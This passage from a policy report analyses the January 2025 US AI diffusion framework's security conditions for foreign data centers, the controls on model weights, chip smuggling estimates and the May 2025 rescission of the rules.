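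None of these provisions depended on a customer's citizenship. The rules treated a Chinese citizen who ran a company headquartered in Paris the same as a French citizen, unless the company had a Chinese parent or the owner had a link to a restricted party. This made the rules easier to defend as nondiscriminatory, but operators had to establish where each company was headquartered, who its parent was, and whether its owner had links to restricted parties.

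BIS gave data center operators little detail on how to vet customers. Paragraph 11 required ongoing "end user due diligence" and five years of records, but did not mention identity documents, checks on a company's real owners or confirmation of where payments came from. The October 2024 application had included a question about how a cloud provider managed tenants' identities and access, and that question remained. But an identity and access system may show only that someone used the right password, not who controls the customer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a separate rule requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities, and BIS could have borrowed from it.

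### Permission to train the largest models

Under paragraph 7, a VEU, including its parent companies and subsidiaries, could not train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the United States and the 18 listed partners without permission. It also could not rent out infrastructure (raw computing power on which customers run their own software) for such training to a company headquartered outside those countries, wherever the chips were.

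The limit on location affected the operators' own work too. By the end of 2025, a company in the United Arab Emirates with National VEU status could have installed about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, these chips could have performed the 10²⁶ operations at the 4E091 threshold in about a month, but the company would have needed BIS's permission to train a model with that much computation. Subject to the other conditions, it could have run existing models or trained smaller ones without that permission. A company limited to the 1,700 chips available under the small-order exception would have needed nearly five years to reach the same threshold, so the chip limit restricted such buyers more than the permission requirement did.

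Paragraph 7 was less clear about American tenants. An American developer renting chips in Malaysia would have its headquarters in an approved country but would be training outside one. Under the paragraph, the VEU could not "train" a model there, which may or may not have barred it from letting a tenant do so. BIS wanted to keep the largest training runs in low-risk countries, which suggests that it meant to include tenants.

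BIS expressly allowed a VEU to fine-tune a covered model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. It also allowed a VEU to let customers send questions to a model through a programming interface, or to rent them chips for inference (running a trained model). BIS said it would prohibit these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. This protected foreign data centers from losing ordinary customers to American ones, but it also left Chinese companies free to use large amounts of remote computing power for purposes other than the largest training runs.

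### What ECCN 4E091 controlled

ECCN 4E091 was a new control-list entry for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS required a license to send these weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies from the United States and the listed partners. It applied a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered elsewhere. The control also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US export rules.

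BIS chose the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's abilities and planned to consider alternatives if better measures became available. Its regulation also showed how to count. For each piece of training data, a simple network performs two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from the result. The total is therefore

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × amount of training data

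A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, assuming it used every parameter for every token.

The developer also had to count some operations performed by other models. It had to include a closed model's training if more than 10 percent of its own training operations used unpublished text that the closed model had generated. Suppose the developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on such text from one closed model. If training the closed model had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be at least 1.4 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. This rule made it harder to avoid the control by copying a stronger model's abilities, but a developer that had bought the text might not know how much computing power was used to train the model that generated it.

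BIS exempted all published weights, as well as closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would fall outside the control. Publication of a better model could therefore exempt a training run that had previously needed permission. A company could decide for itself whether its model qualified, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or it could ask BIS. The exemption also affected customer screening, because paragraph 7 covered only models within ECCN 4E091.

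*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these exemptions made the control largely symbolic because a foreign developer that could not buy a closed American model could download an open one. BIS answered that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also valued open models for research, including safety research, and for small companies' products. BIS reasoned that nobody had reason to steal a closed model if an equally capable one was free to download.

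That answer is convincing for models that are no better than the open ones. The control therefore serves to delay access to the most capable closed models, a narrower purpose than its worldwide reach suggests. The delay would last only as long as open models stayed behind, but it could still matter, particularly because BIS thought one leak might permanently give a terrorist group a model's full abilities.

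### The warning sign for cloud providers

BIS publishes "red flags", facts that should make a company ask more questions before a transaction. In January 2025 it added red flag 28 for cloud providers that help train a 4E091 model for a customer that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, outside the United States and the listed partners. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to obtain one.

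This duty was much lighter than the one in paragraph 7. For example, an American cloud provider without VEU status could train a very large model in Virginia for the US subsidiary of a Saudi company, but it had to ask about the weights. If the customer later sent them to Saudi Arabia without a license, BIS might accuse the provider of aiding the violation. A provider with Universal VEU status was also subject to paragraph 7, which had no exception for training in the United States, so the outcome depended on whether the subsidiary counted as headquartered in the United States or in Saudi Arabia.

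BIS was not consistent about who had to respond to the warning sign. Its preamble described cloud providers in the United States that served American subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the regulation covered any foreign customer from an unlisted country and was not limited to providers in the United States. A provider that followed only the preamble's example could have overlooked a Saudi parent company that rented the chips directly.

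Paragraph 7 of the VEU rules mentioned only the customer's headquarters, not its ultimate parent. But buyers in listed countries that used the ordinary license exception had to promise not to provide infrastructure for training covered models if the customer's ultimate parent was based outside those countries. A data center in Osaka that bought chips under the license exception could not train such a model for the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese company without permission. A VEU in Osaka apparently could, if the subsidiary counted as headquartered in Tokyo. BIS probably did not intend to give VEUs this extra freedom.

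### Three customers at a Malaysian data center

Suppose a Malaysian operator with National VEU status receives three requests for computing power. One comes from a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, another from that company's unlisted subsidiary in Singapore, and the third from a startup in Kuala Lumpur that resells computing time.

The operator may not give a Chinese company on the Entity List any servers without permission, and it needs permission to let the company train a 4E091 model. The rules are less clear if the company only wants to run an existing model. The Entity List mainly restricts exports to the parties on it, and BIS did not consider computing services to be exports. Paragraph 7 also expressly does not prohibit renting chips for inference. But paragraph 9 forbids "activities described in part 744", which contains the Entity List rules, and BIS might have read that phrase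 to cover services for a listed company. If the work supports the Chinese military, paragraph 9 clearly forbids it. A cautious operator would turn the company away or ask BIS first.

In January 2025, a listing did not automatically cover a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS later adopted a rule covering subsidiaries at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended it. The operator could therefore rent chips to the Singapore subsidiary for inference, as long as the subsidiary was not acting for its parent in a way that brought the work under one of the prohibitions. Training a 4E091 model would need permission regardless of the subsidiary's Chinese parent, because neither Singapore nor Malaysia was a listed partner. The parent would matter if the subsidiary were to take delivery of the servers, since exporters already needed a license to supply chips to any company with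 a Chinese ultimate parent.

A local startup that appears on no restricted list and has no Chinese owner may rent chips for inference, but the operator needs permission to let it train a 4E091 model. The startup may also resell access to its own customers. If one of them is a Chinese military laboratory, the operator has broken paragraph 9, even if it has never heard of the laboratory. BIS might not learn of this from the operator's half-yearly report, which must list customers, because the requirement doesn't specify whether that includes a reseller's customers.

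The operator could require the startup to identify its customers, keep usage logs and forbid those customers to resell the computing time. The operator could also refuse to serve resellers. BIS did not specifically require any of these steps, but the duty of "end user due diligence" it imposed suggests that checking only the startup would not have been enough.

### What a provider can find out

The company that asked for the 2009 opinion told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it could not see what application a customer was running. It also said that its software assigned work to whichever machines were free, making it impossible to tell whether a given user was on a machine with restricted access. BIS accepted the second point and decided that the license exception's access restrictions did not apply when several systems might be in use and the provider could not distinguish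 access to each one.

This objection is weaker for large AI training runs. A customer normally reserves thousands of chips for weeks, and the provider has to know which ones in order to send a bill. The provider can also use the bill to rule out the largest runs without inspecting the customer's data. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations in a year. A customer would need at least 3,200 H100s for a year, or 12,800 for three months, to reach 10²⁶ operations. These chip counts halve if the customer uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast. The provider could immediately clear a customer with 500 chips for six months on this check.

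The calculation sets an upper limit on training, but it cannot show whether a large customer is training a model. A company might rent 20,000 chips for a year to answer questions from the public. The provider could look at network traffic, which usually follows a different pattern during training, or ask for a written description of the work. A dishonest customer could disguise the traffic or lie in the description. More intrusive monitoring might catch the deception, but it would give the provider access to trade secrets, including the weights that BIS wanted to protect.

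A customer could also split training between providers, for example by training a model for two months with one, then copying the partly trained weights to another and continuing there. Paragraph 7 covered training "in whole or in part", so both providers would need permission if the finished model fell within ECCN 4E091. But each provider's records might show too few operations to raise suspicion. To detect this, providers would need to ask where a model came from and what the customer planned to do next, or share customer information with competitors.

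A company's headquarters can be just as hard to establish, and the guidelines did not define the term. A developer might register in Singapore and hold board meetings there but keep most of its engineers in Beijing. Corporate records would support the Singapore address, while logins might suggest that the company was run from China. Login locations are also unreliable because customers can route their connections through another country.

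Providers could reasonably object to being held responsible for facts that customers can hide so easily. BIS's strongest reply would be that providers accepted the conditions in return for far more chips than they could otherwise buy. That is a good argument for requiring serious checks, especially of customers large enough to train a 4E091 model, but a weaker one for holding a provider responsible when a customer deceives it despite those checks. BIS could have addressed this by listing the checks it considered sufficient and protecting providers that carried them out.

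## Which requirements went beyond preventing diversion

A requirement went beyond preventing diversion if it would still serve a purpose when every AI chip stayed where BIS approved it and no restricted party could use it, in person or over a network. BIS would then learn little from counting the chips. But a rule against storing one developer's model weights on a device that other companies use would matter as much as before, because a thief can copy weights without moving a chip.

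The clauses used several lists of restricted parties. For this test, "restricted party" means anyone on the Entity List or a US sanctions list, and any government body or company from Country Group D:5 or Macau. This definition is broader than those in most of the clauses, some of which let ordinary Chinese companies rent chips. Its breadth makes the test harder for a requirement to pass, because it assumes away more of the dangers that the requirement might have guarded against.

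### Applying the test

The first assumption in the table is that the chips stay put, and the second is that restricted parties also lose network access. Requirements that lose their purpose under the first assumption were about diversion in the strict sense, and those that lose it only when the second is added were about remote access.

| Requirement (paragraph) | Purpose left if every chip stays in place | Purpose left if restricted parties also have no access | Result |
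|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and shipment security (10, 16) | Measuring chip limits | Measuring chip limits | Mostly diversion |
| Entry control (14(f)) | Stopping intruders from copying data or tampering with servers | The same | Mixed |
| Cybersecurity (14, 15(a)–(b)) | Protecting data; recording remote use | Protecting data | Mostly beyond diversion |
| Weight storage (8, 15(c)) | Protecting the largest closed models | The same | Beyond chip diversion |
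| Staff vetting (18) | Excluding insiders who might copy data or give others access | Excluding insiders who might copy data | Mixed |
| Supplier limits (3) | Closing hidden routes into the network; reducing reliance on Chinese technology | The same | Beyond diversion |
| Customer screening for military and listed users (9(a)–(b), 11) | Denying them computing power | Very little | Depends on remote access |
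| Ban on uses that enable human rights abuses (9(c)) | Preventing abuses by any customer | Preventing abuses by unrestricted customers | Beyond diversion |
| Permission to train the largest models (7) | Keeping the largest training runs in the United States and 18 partner countries | The same | Beyond diversion |
| Location percentages (6) | Keeping most of a company's computing power in those countries | The same | Beyond diversion |

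Only the inventory and shipment rules dealt almost entirely with diversion. BIS also needed the inventory to check whether a company had kept to its location percentages.

A requirement can help to prevent diversion and also serve another purpose, as the location percentages did. In the preamble, BIS wrote that it wanted large clusters in countries with comparatively low risks of "diversion or misuse". It also argued that US national security requires technological leadership in AI, a reason for the percentages that would apply even if no chips were smuggled.

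The results are mixed because some measures protect everything in a building. A guard who stops someone from carrying out a server will also stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. BIS gave paragraph 14 the heading "Baseline Security of Chips and Data", so it evidently meant to cover both, but the paragraph's details are mostly about data. Encrypting a drive doesn't stop anyone from removing a chip, and BIS assigned its highest security category to model weights and training techniques but gave the chips no category.

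Staff vetting is more evenly balanced between preventing diversion and other aims. Someone who used to work for a Chinese military laboratory might steal chips, open an account for a former colleague or copy a customer's model. BIS used one employment test for all these risks, and the text doesn't show which it thought most likely.

### If remote access counts as diversion

Diversion, as this report has used the term so far, requires a controlled item to move. A data center that rents chips to the Chinese military does not move them, so on a strict reading the customer rules in paragraph 9 went beyond preventing diversion. Many officials would find this reading too narrow, because a laboratory in Shenzhen ends up with the same trained model whether the chips are in its own building or in Malaysia.

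Remote access is less dangerous than smuggling in some cases, because a provider can cut off a remote customer and may have records of what the customer did, while the US government has little hope of recovering a smuggled server. But these advantages depend on the provider noticing something wrong before the customer has finished.

BIS generally wrote about diversion and misuse together, which avoided the question of whether remote access counts as diversion. If it does, the military and intelligence bans in paragraph 9 were ordinary anti-diversion rules, as were most of the duty to check customers and part of the usage-log requirement in paragraph 15.

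The training clause is harder to reclassify as a measure against diversion. It applied to customers from India, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia that had no connection with China. BIS was apparently concerned that a very large model trained in one of these countries would be easier to steal or misuse. That is a reason to restrict the training, but exporting the chips would lead to this harm only if someone trained the model there, failed to protect it and lost it to a dangerous user.

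BIS also called the theft of model weights "diversion". ECCN 4E091 controlled the weights of the largest closed models, so an unlicensed copy in Beijing would be a diverted item, like a smuggled server. On this view, the weight-storage clauses prevented diversion of the model rather than the chip.

That explanation accounts for only some of the data BIS protected. Paragraph 14 also gave the highest protection to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training", which ECCN 4E091 did not control. The rest of the cybersecurity standard covered a data center's systems generally, whether or not the center held any controlled models.

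### How many chips smugglers moved

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about 13 times the number of chips that the diffusion framework let a middle-group country license over three years.

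Epoch AI reached this figure by averaging two estimates made from different evidence:

- **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** Epoch AI added up alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up on the assumption that the public had learned of about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of about 530,000.
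- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most of them selling somewhere between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through such vendors. This gave a median of about 700,000.

The first estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate, which has little evidence to support it. Epoch AI based this rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than those crimes, because the goods are expensive and come from very few manufacturers, or harder, because much of it happens outside the United States.

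Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, one involving the American server maker Supermicro and the other the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. If the Megaspeed chips turn out to be in a warehouse in Malaysia, the known total falls by more than a third.

Other estimates are broadly similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 chips for the same year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates provides limited support for them, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its vendor estimate on the CNAS method.

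Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In a September 2026 item listed on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It doesn't prove smuggling, since two countries' customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap is large and investigators already suspected diversion in Malaysia.

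### How the chips got out

In the largest prosecution, which became public in 2026, the US Justice Department accused several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI's description of the indictment, they sold the servers to a pass-through company that could not store or use them, and brokers then took most of them to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 but is less precise about the rest. According to Epoch AI, no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

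The prosecutions of 2025 involved far fewer chips. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covered about 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believed had reached China. The ALX Solutions case involved about 1,600 chips, and the Janford Realtor case involved 400 older A100s. Cases of this size help show how smugglers work, but it would take hundreds of them to account for Epoch AI's median.

Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the company denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 of the chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors counted about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. Because there may be an innocent explanation, Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

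Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

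Huang blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies, so Nvidia may be two sales away from the eventual user. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he also told the senators that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed when it refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel then stopped shipments to the company.

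It is still unclear what the government knew and when. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. If officials already had doubts while the shipments continued, better reports from the data center might not have changed much.

The VEU requirements would have helped with some of these routes:

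| Route | Relevant clauses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A sham buyer passes servers to brokers | Shipment plan (16), inventory (10), audits (11) | The buyer could avoid all of them by not applying for VEU status |
| A cloud company receives more chips than its sites hold | Inventory (10), audits (11), ownership review (13) | False reports could go unnoticed between visits |
| Small buyers resell a few chips at a time | None for buyers without VEU status | Such buyers could use the small-order exception |
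| A Chinese company rents chips abroad | Customer bans (9), training permission (7) | Ordinary companies could still run models and train smaller ones |

The clauses would probably have been most useful against the second route. Nvidia had no legal power to open Megaspeed's boxes, and its main sanction was to stop selling. A company with VEU status would have agreed in advance to US inspections, and BIS could have revoked that status worldwide if the company refused one. Inspectors could also have compared the supplier's delivery figures with what was in the building.

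The worldwide license requirement and the chip limits would have hindered a sham buyer more than any security clause. The servers in the Supermicro case contained chips equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, nearly three times the standard three-year allocation for a middle-group country. A pass-through company in such a country could not legally have obtained that many without VEU status, and it would have struggled to show BIS a data center to put them in. It could still have lied about the destination country or used several front companies.

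In these cases, according to Epoch AI, the alleged smugglers bought chips, or arranged for someone else to buy them, and then sent them on. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone broke into a data center, so permanent guards, alarmed exits and encrypted drives would have done very little to stop them. The physical and network requirements therefore addressed a different threat from the smuggling reported so far.

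That is not good evidence against those requirements, because a list of smuggled chips could not include stolen model weights. Weight theft may also be harder to discover than server theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Epoch AI left overseas cloud computing out of its estimate because, as of April 2026, US export controls generally permitted Chinese customers to use it, subject to limits on end uses and checks against sanctions lists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a broader definition of China's computing power that is not limited to chips within the country.

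The difference could be large, because one company's rentals in one country could approach Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so that capacity could power about 450,000 of them. This is a rough upper limit, since ByteDance may use some of the capacity for ordinary servers.

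Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the December hearing by treating chip smuggling and rental as parts of one problem. He cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, published by Hendrix (2026). Scott called this unacceptable and described remote access as one of the ways companies "evade or outright violate" export controls. But evading a control is different from violating it, and much of the rental was probably legal at the time.

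The January 2025 clauses would have restricted this business only when a customer trained a model above the threshold. ByteDance could still have used a VEU's data center to train a series of models just below it without BIS's permission. A government whose main worry was Chinese access to computing power would have wanted to limit the total amount a customer could rent. BIS had suggested such a limit as a possible condition in the October 2024 program but did not include it in the January 2025 guidelines.

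### No conditions on testing or releasing models

None of the 19 paragraphs in the January 2025 guidelines expressly required a recipient to evaluate models for dangerous behavior, publish a safety policy or limit what it released to the public. An American company with VEU status could have trained a very powerful model in Japan, done no safety testing and offered the model to anyone over the internet without breaching the guidelines, unless someone used the chips for a purpose that paragraph 9 prohibited.

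A VEU had to protect a closed model from theft under strict rules, but it could release the same model for anyone to download for free because BIS exempted intentional publication.

The NSA guidance that paragraph 15 made mandatory is about protecting AI systems from attackers. Some of the testing it involves may also reveal how a model behaves, but BIS did not use the guidance to ask whether a model would help a user make a biological weapon, or what the company should do if it would.

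The US AI Safety Institute had a small part in the framework. Its technical opinions compared a closed model's capabilities with those of the best open model. A less capable closed model was exempt from the weight controls, even if it behaved unsafely.

BIS considered safety when it designed the framework. In the preamble, it noted that developers usually build in safeguards to stop their models from assisting with weapons, and that someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. It also argued that a gradual spread of advanced models would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop ways to reduce them. The weight-storage clauses and the limits on training could have supported safety work in this way, but they depended on someone else to do that work.

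The government had a separate policy for American developers. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. ECCN 4E091 used the same threshold. BIS proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024. It could have extended a similar duty to foreign companies through VEU status, but didn't. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, five days after BIS published the diffusion framework.

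A practical reason for leaving such a duty out is that many data center operators rent chips to other companies and never see those companies' models. An operator could have required its largest tenants to provide test results, but it would often have lacked the expertise to judge them. This reason is weaker for companies such as Google and Microsoft, which develop models as well as run data centers.

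None of the five sample conditions that BIS published in the Federal Register in October 2024 concerned model testing. BIS could have added a testing condition to an individual approval letter, and in January 2025 it kept similar freedom to add conditions for National VEUs. But it gave up that freedom for a Universal VEU's original approval, so it could not require a safety test at that stage from the companies most likely to be training the largest models.

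### Ordinary security, or regulation of foreign companies

The best argument that these were ordinary security requirements is that officials worry about what a chip like the H100 can compute and the models that result, rather than the chip itself. If the danger lies in how the chip is used, a seller has good reason to ask about the buyer's network, staff and customers as well as its physical security.

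Such requirements have precedents in other sensitive trades. Foreign governments that buy Stinger missiles from the United States agree to store them securely and to let US officials check them by serial number. They do this on their own territory and at their own expense, and few people would say it gives the United States control of their armies. A cloud company that wants 100,000 advanced chips could likewise accept some inspection.

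When the framework came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented it as a way to advance AI innovation while protecting national security. BIS saw some risk even with approved companies in allied countries, so it could not rely on choosing good customers. It also wrote that American developers might need to build clusters and store models abroad to serve foreign customers. On this view, security conditions let BIS approve exports it would otherwise have refused.

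The December 2026 hearing gave this side some political support. Senator Scott asked whether the government could trust companies with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Scott was talking about American companies, but the government would find it difficult to supervise Nvidia closely while exempting the foreign cloud companies that end up with its chips.

The opposing argument is that BIS used chip sales to regulate whole companies. Oracle's Ken Glueck called the planned rule "wildly overbroad," but he was mainly objecting to the licensing system. The text of the security guidelines is better evidence for the critics' argument.

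Paragraph 9 applied only to the use of items subject to US export rules, a natural limit for an export agency, but paragraph 7 had no such limit. It barred a VEU and its parents and subsidiaries from training a model "specified in ECCN 4E091" outside the listed countries without permission. Read literally, that covered a parent company in Abu Dhabi that trained such a model entirely on Huawei chips. BIS may have assumed that nobody could train one without American technology, but it did not write that into the clause.

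The investment rules also went beyond preventing diversion, since they covered a parent fund's other holdings even if those businesses would never handle Nvidia chips.

The chip limits left a company planning a very large data center in Malaysia little real choice, so its consent to all these conditions shows only that it wanted the chips, not that each condition was reasonable to require in return. BIS could still cite companies' consent in defense of the conditions. The Export Control Reform Act also allows it to authorize exports and take "any other action necessary" to carry out the act, as long as the law does not otherwise prohibit it.

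The two arguments are each right about different clauses.

The inventory, shipping and inspection requirements were ordinary security measures. They concerned the goods BIS had approved, and the Megaspeed allegations show why a seller's government would want them. The main problem was the long gap between reports.

**Buildings and networks.** Some protection was reasonable for any site with thousands of expensive chips. But BIS applied FedRAMP High to every VEU data center, even one that ran only models anyone could download. Such a site had no secret weights to protect, so the standard mainly secured customers' other data. BIS could have reserved the strictest controls for sites that held closed models above the threshold.

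Dedicated devices and limits on output were sensible precautions for stored model weights, which are extremely valuable. The rule about who could own or operate the building went further, because it applied no matter how well a company protected the model.

Background checks on staff had an ordinary purpose, and employers with sensitive equipment commonly run them. BIS also allowed operators to escort anyone who failed. However, the test was too broad because it excluded anyone who had ever worked for certain governments.

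BIS had a security reason to remove Huawei equipment from the network that controlled the chips. It had a much weaker security reason to discourage a company from using Chinese AI chips in a separate building or to tell the company's parent where to invest, and those rules were mostly about competition with China.

**Customers.** A ban on helping the Chinese military was a normal condition for sensitive technology, whether or not remote access counts as diversion. The human rights ban had some precedent, since BIS had cited mass surveillance as a reason for the first AI chip controls in 2022. But the human rights ban made private companies responsible for judging what counted as censorship or unlawful surveillance, sometimes by the governments of the countries where they operated.

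The training and location clauses regulated operations most directly. A company could protect its chips perfectly, serve no Chinese customers and still need US permission to train a large model in its own country. National security advisor Jake Sullivan wanted to keep such training in the United States and closely allied countries. That policy is coherent and may be wise, but an Indian company could not have satisfied it by improving its security.

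## The May 2025 rescission and the legal status of the requirements

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the diffusion framework, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to replace it. BIS did not formally rescind the framework until November 19, 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the security requirements remained in the regulations, but no data center appears to have had to meet them.

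### What the department announced

The Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the framework. It said that BIS would publish a Federal Register notice to formalize the rescission and would later issue a replacement, but it gave no timeline for the replacement and did not describe its contents, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The department also published two versions of the press release, describing the rescission as "announced" on the web page and "initiated" in the PDF, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process.

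The stated objections were mostly about complexity, innovation and diplomacy. In a statement quoted by Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation. The press release also said the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, an objection to the country groups. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised "a bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI technology with trusted countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

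These statements did not single out the security requirements. The complaint about bureaucracy could apply to a yearly FedRAMP assessment as easily as to a chip limit, but it was not an argument that foreign data centers needed less protection. BIS's plans also suggest that it still wanted some security conditions. In the government's regulatory agenda, BIS said it would rescind "portions" of the framework and write a more streamlined one for the "secure deployment" of American AI technology abroad, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A developer designing a data center in mid-2025 therefore could not safely assume that such requirements were gone permanently.

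### The guidance issued the same day

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement, according to Akin Gump. They covered chips used to train AI models, signs of diversion, and China's own advanced chips. BIS used them to explain how it would apply existing rules, not to create new license requirements, so a company that ignored the guidance would break the law only if it also broke one of those rules.

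The document on training relied on the "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR, which require a license even for goods that normally need none if the supplier knows they are for certain dangerous uses. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes the policy as a warning that knowing the chips will be used to train AI models can lead to license requirements or penalties. BIS was concerned with training models for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau when the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

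In such a case, a supplier might need a license to sell chips to a Malaysian cloud company that it knew would do this kind of training. If the cloud company already had the chips, it might need a license before using them for that training. An American who helped with the training might also need one, even without supplying any chips.

The policy differed from the January 2025 customer clauses as follows:

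| | Training permission (paragraph 7) | Military and intelligence ban (paragraph 9) | May 2025 policy on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | VEUs, with their parents and subsidiaries | VEUs | Suppliers, data centers and Americans providing support |
| Customers of concern | Any headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners | Military and intelligence bodies from D:5 countries or Macau | Companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau |
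| Trigger | Training a closed model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold | Use of the chips to support such a body | Knowledge that the model would support one of the dangerous uses |
| Consequence | BIS permission needed | Prohibited | License needed under part 744 |
| Source of the duty | Condition of VEU status | Condition of VEU status | Existing export rules, as BIS interpreted them |

The May policy covered many more data centers than the January clauses, because it did not depend on VEU status, but it covered far fewer customers. If a Saudi company with no Chinese connection wanted to train a very large closed model in Malaysia, a VEU would have needed BIS's permission under paragraph 7, whereas the May policy did not address this case. If an ordinary Chinese software company had the same plan, the VEU would again have needed permission. Under the May policy, whether permission was needed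 depended on what the supplier or data center knew about the model's eventual use.

The May policy's knowledge requirement also made it easier to satisfy than paragraph 9, which made a VEU responsible for ensuring that no forbidden use took place. A provider that checked honestly and was deceived would generally not have had the knowledge that part 744 requires. But BIS treats awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable as knowledge, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to ask questions.

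The document on diversion listed signs that should prompt those questions. One was a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another was a data center that could not show it had the power, cooling and space to run the servers. That second check is well suited to a case like the alleged Supermicro scheme, in which the buyer had nowhere to use the servers it ordered. A supplier that found such a sign could still make the sale, but it had to resolve the suspicion first. If it sold without doing so, BIS could use that as evidence that it knew about a violation.

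The May 2025 guidance was much weaker than the chip accounting and inspections in the VEU guidelines because BIS mostly asked suppliers to investigate buyers before delivery. If a buyer passed those checks and resold the chips a year later, the guidance required no regular report that would reveal the resale to BIS.

The third document warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 in the EAR forbids companies to deal in goods when they know that a violation has occurred, so merely using an Ascend chip could be risky. BIS softened the wording on this point in an updated press release on May 16. The third document partly overlapped with paragraph 3 of the VEU guidelines, but that paragraph covered any Chinese manufacturer's AI chips above the threshold, even if they were made legally.

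The May guidance contained no equivalent of the rules on buildings, staff vetting or stored model weights. BIS focused on smuggling and the most dangerous forms of remote access, and left data protection to the companies involved.

### Unenforced, but still in the regulations

An agency can usually announce in a single day that it will not enforce a rule. To remove the rule, it has to publish an amendment in the Federal Register, and until then the old text remains law. A later official could start enforcing it again without writing a new rule.

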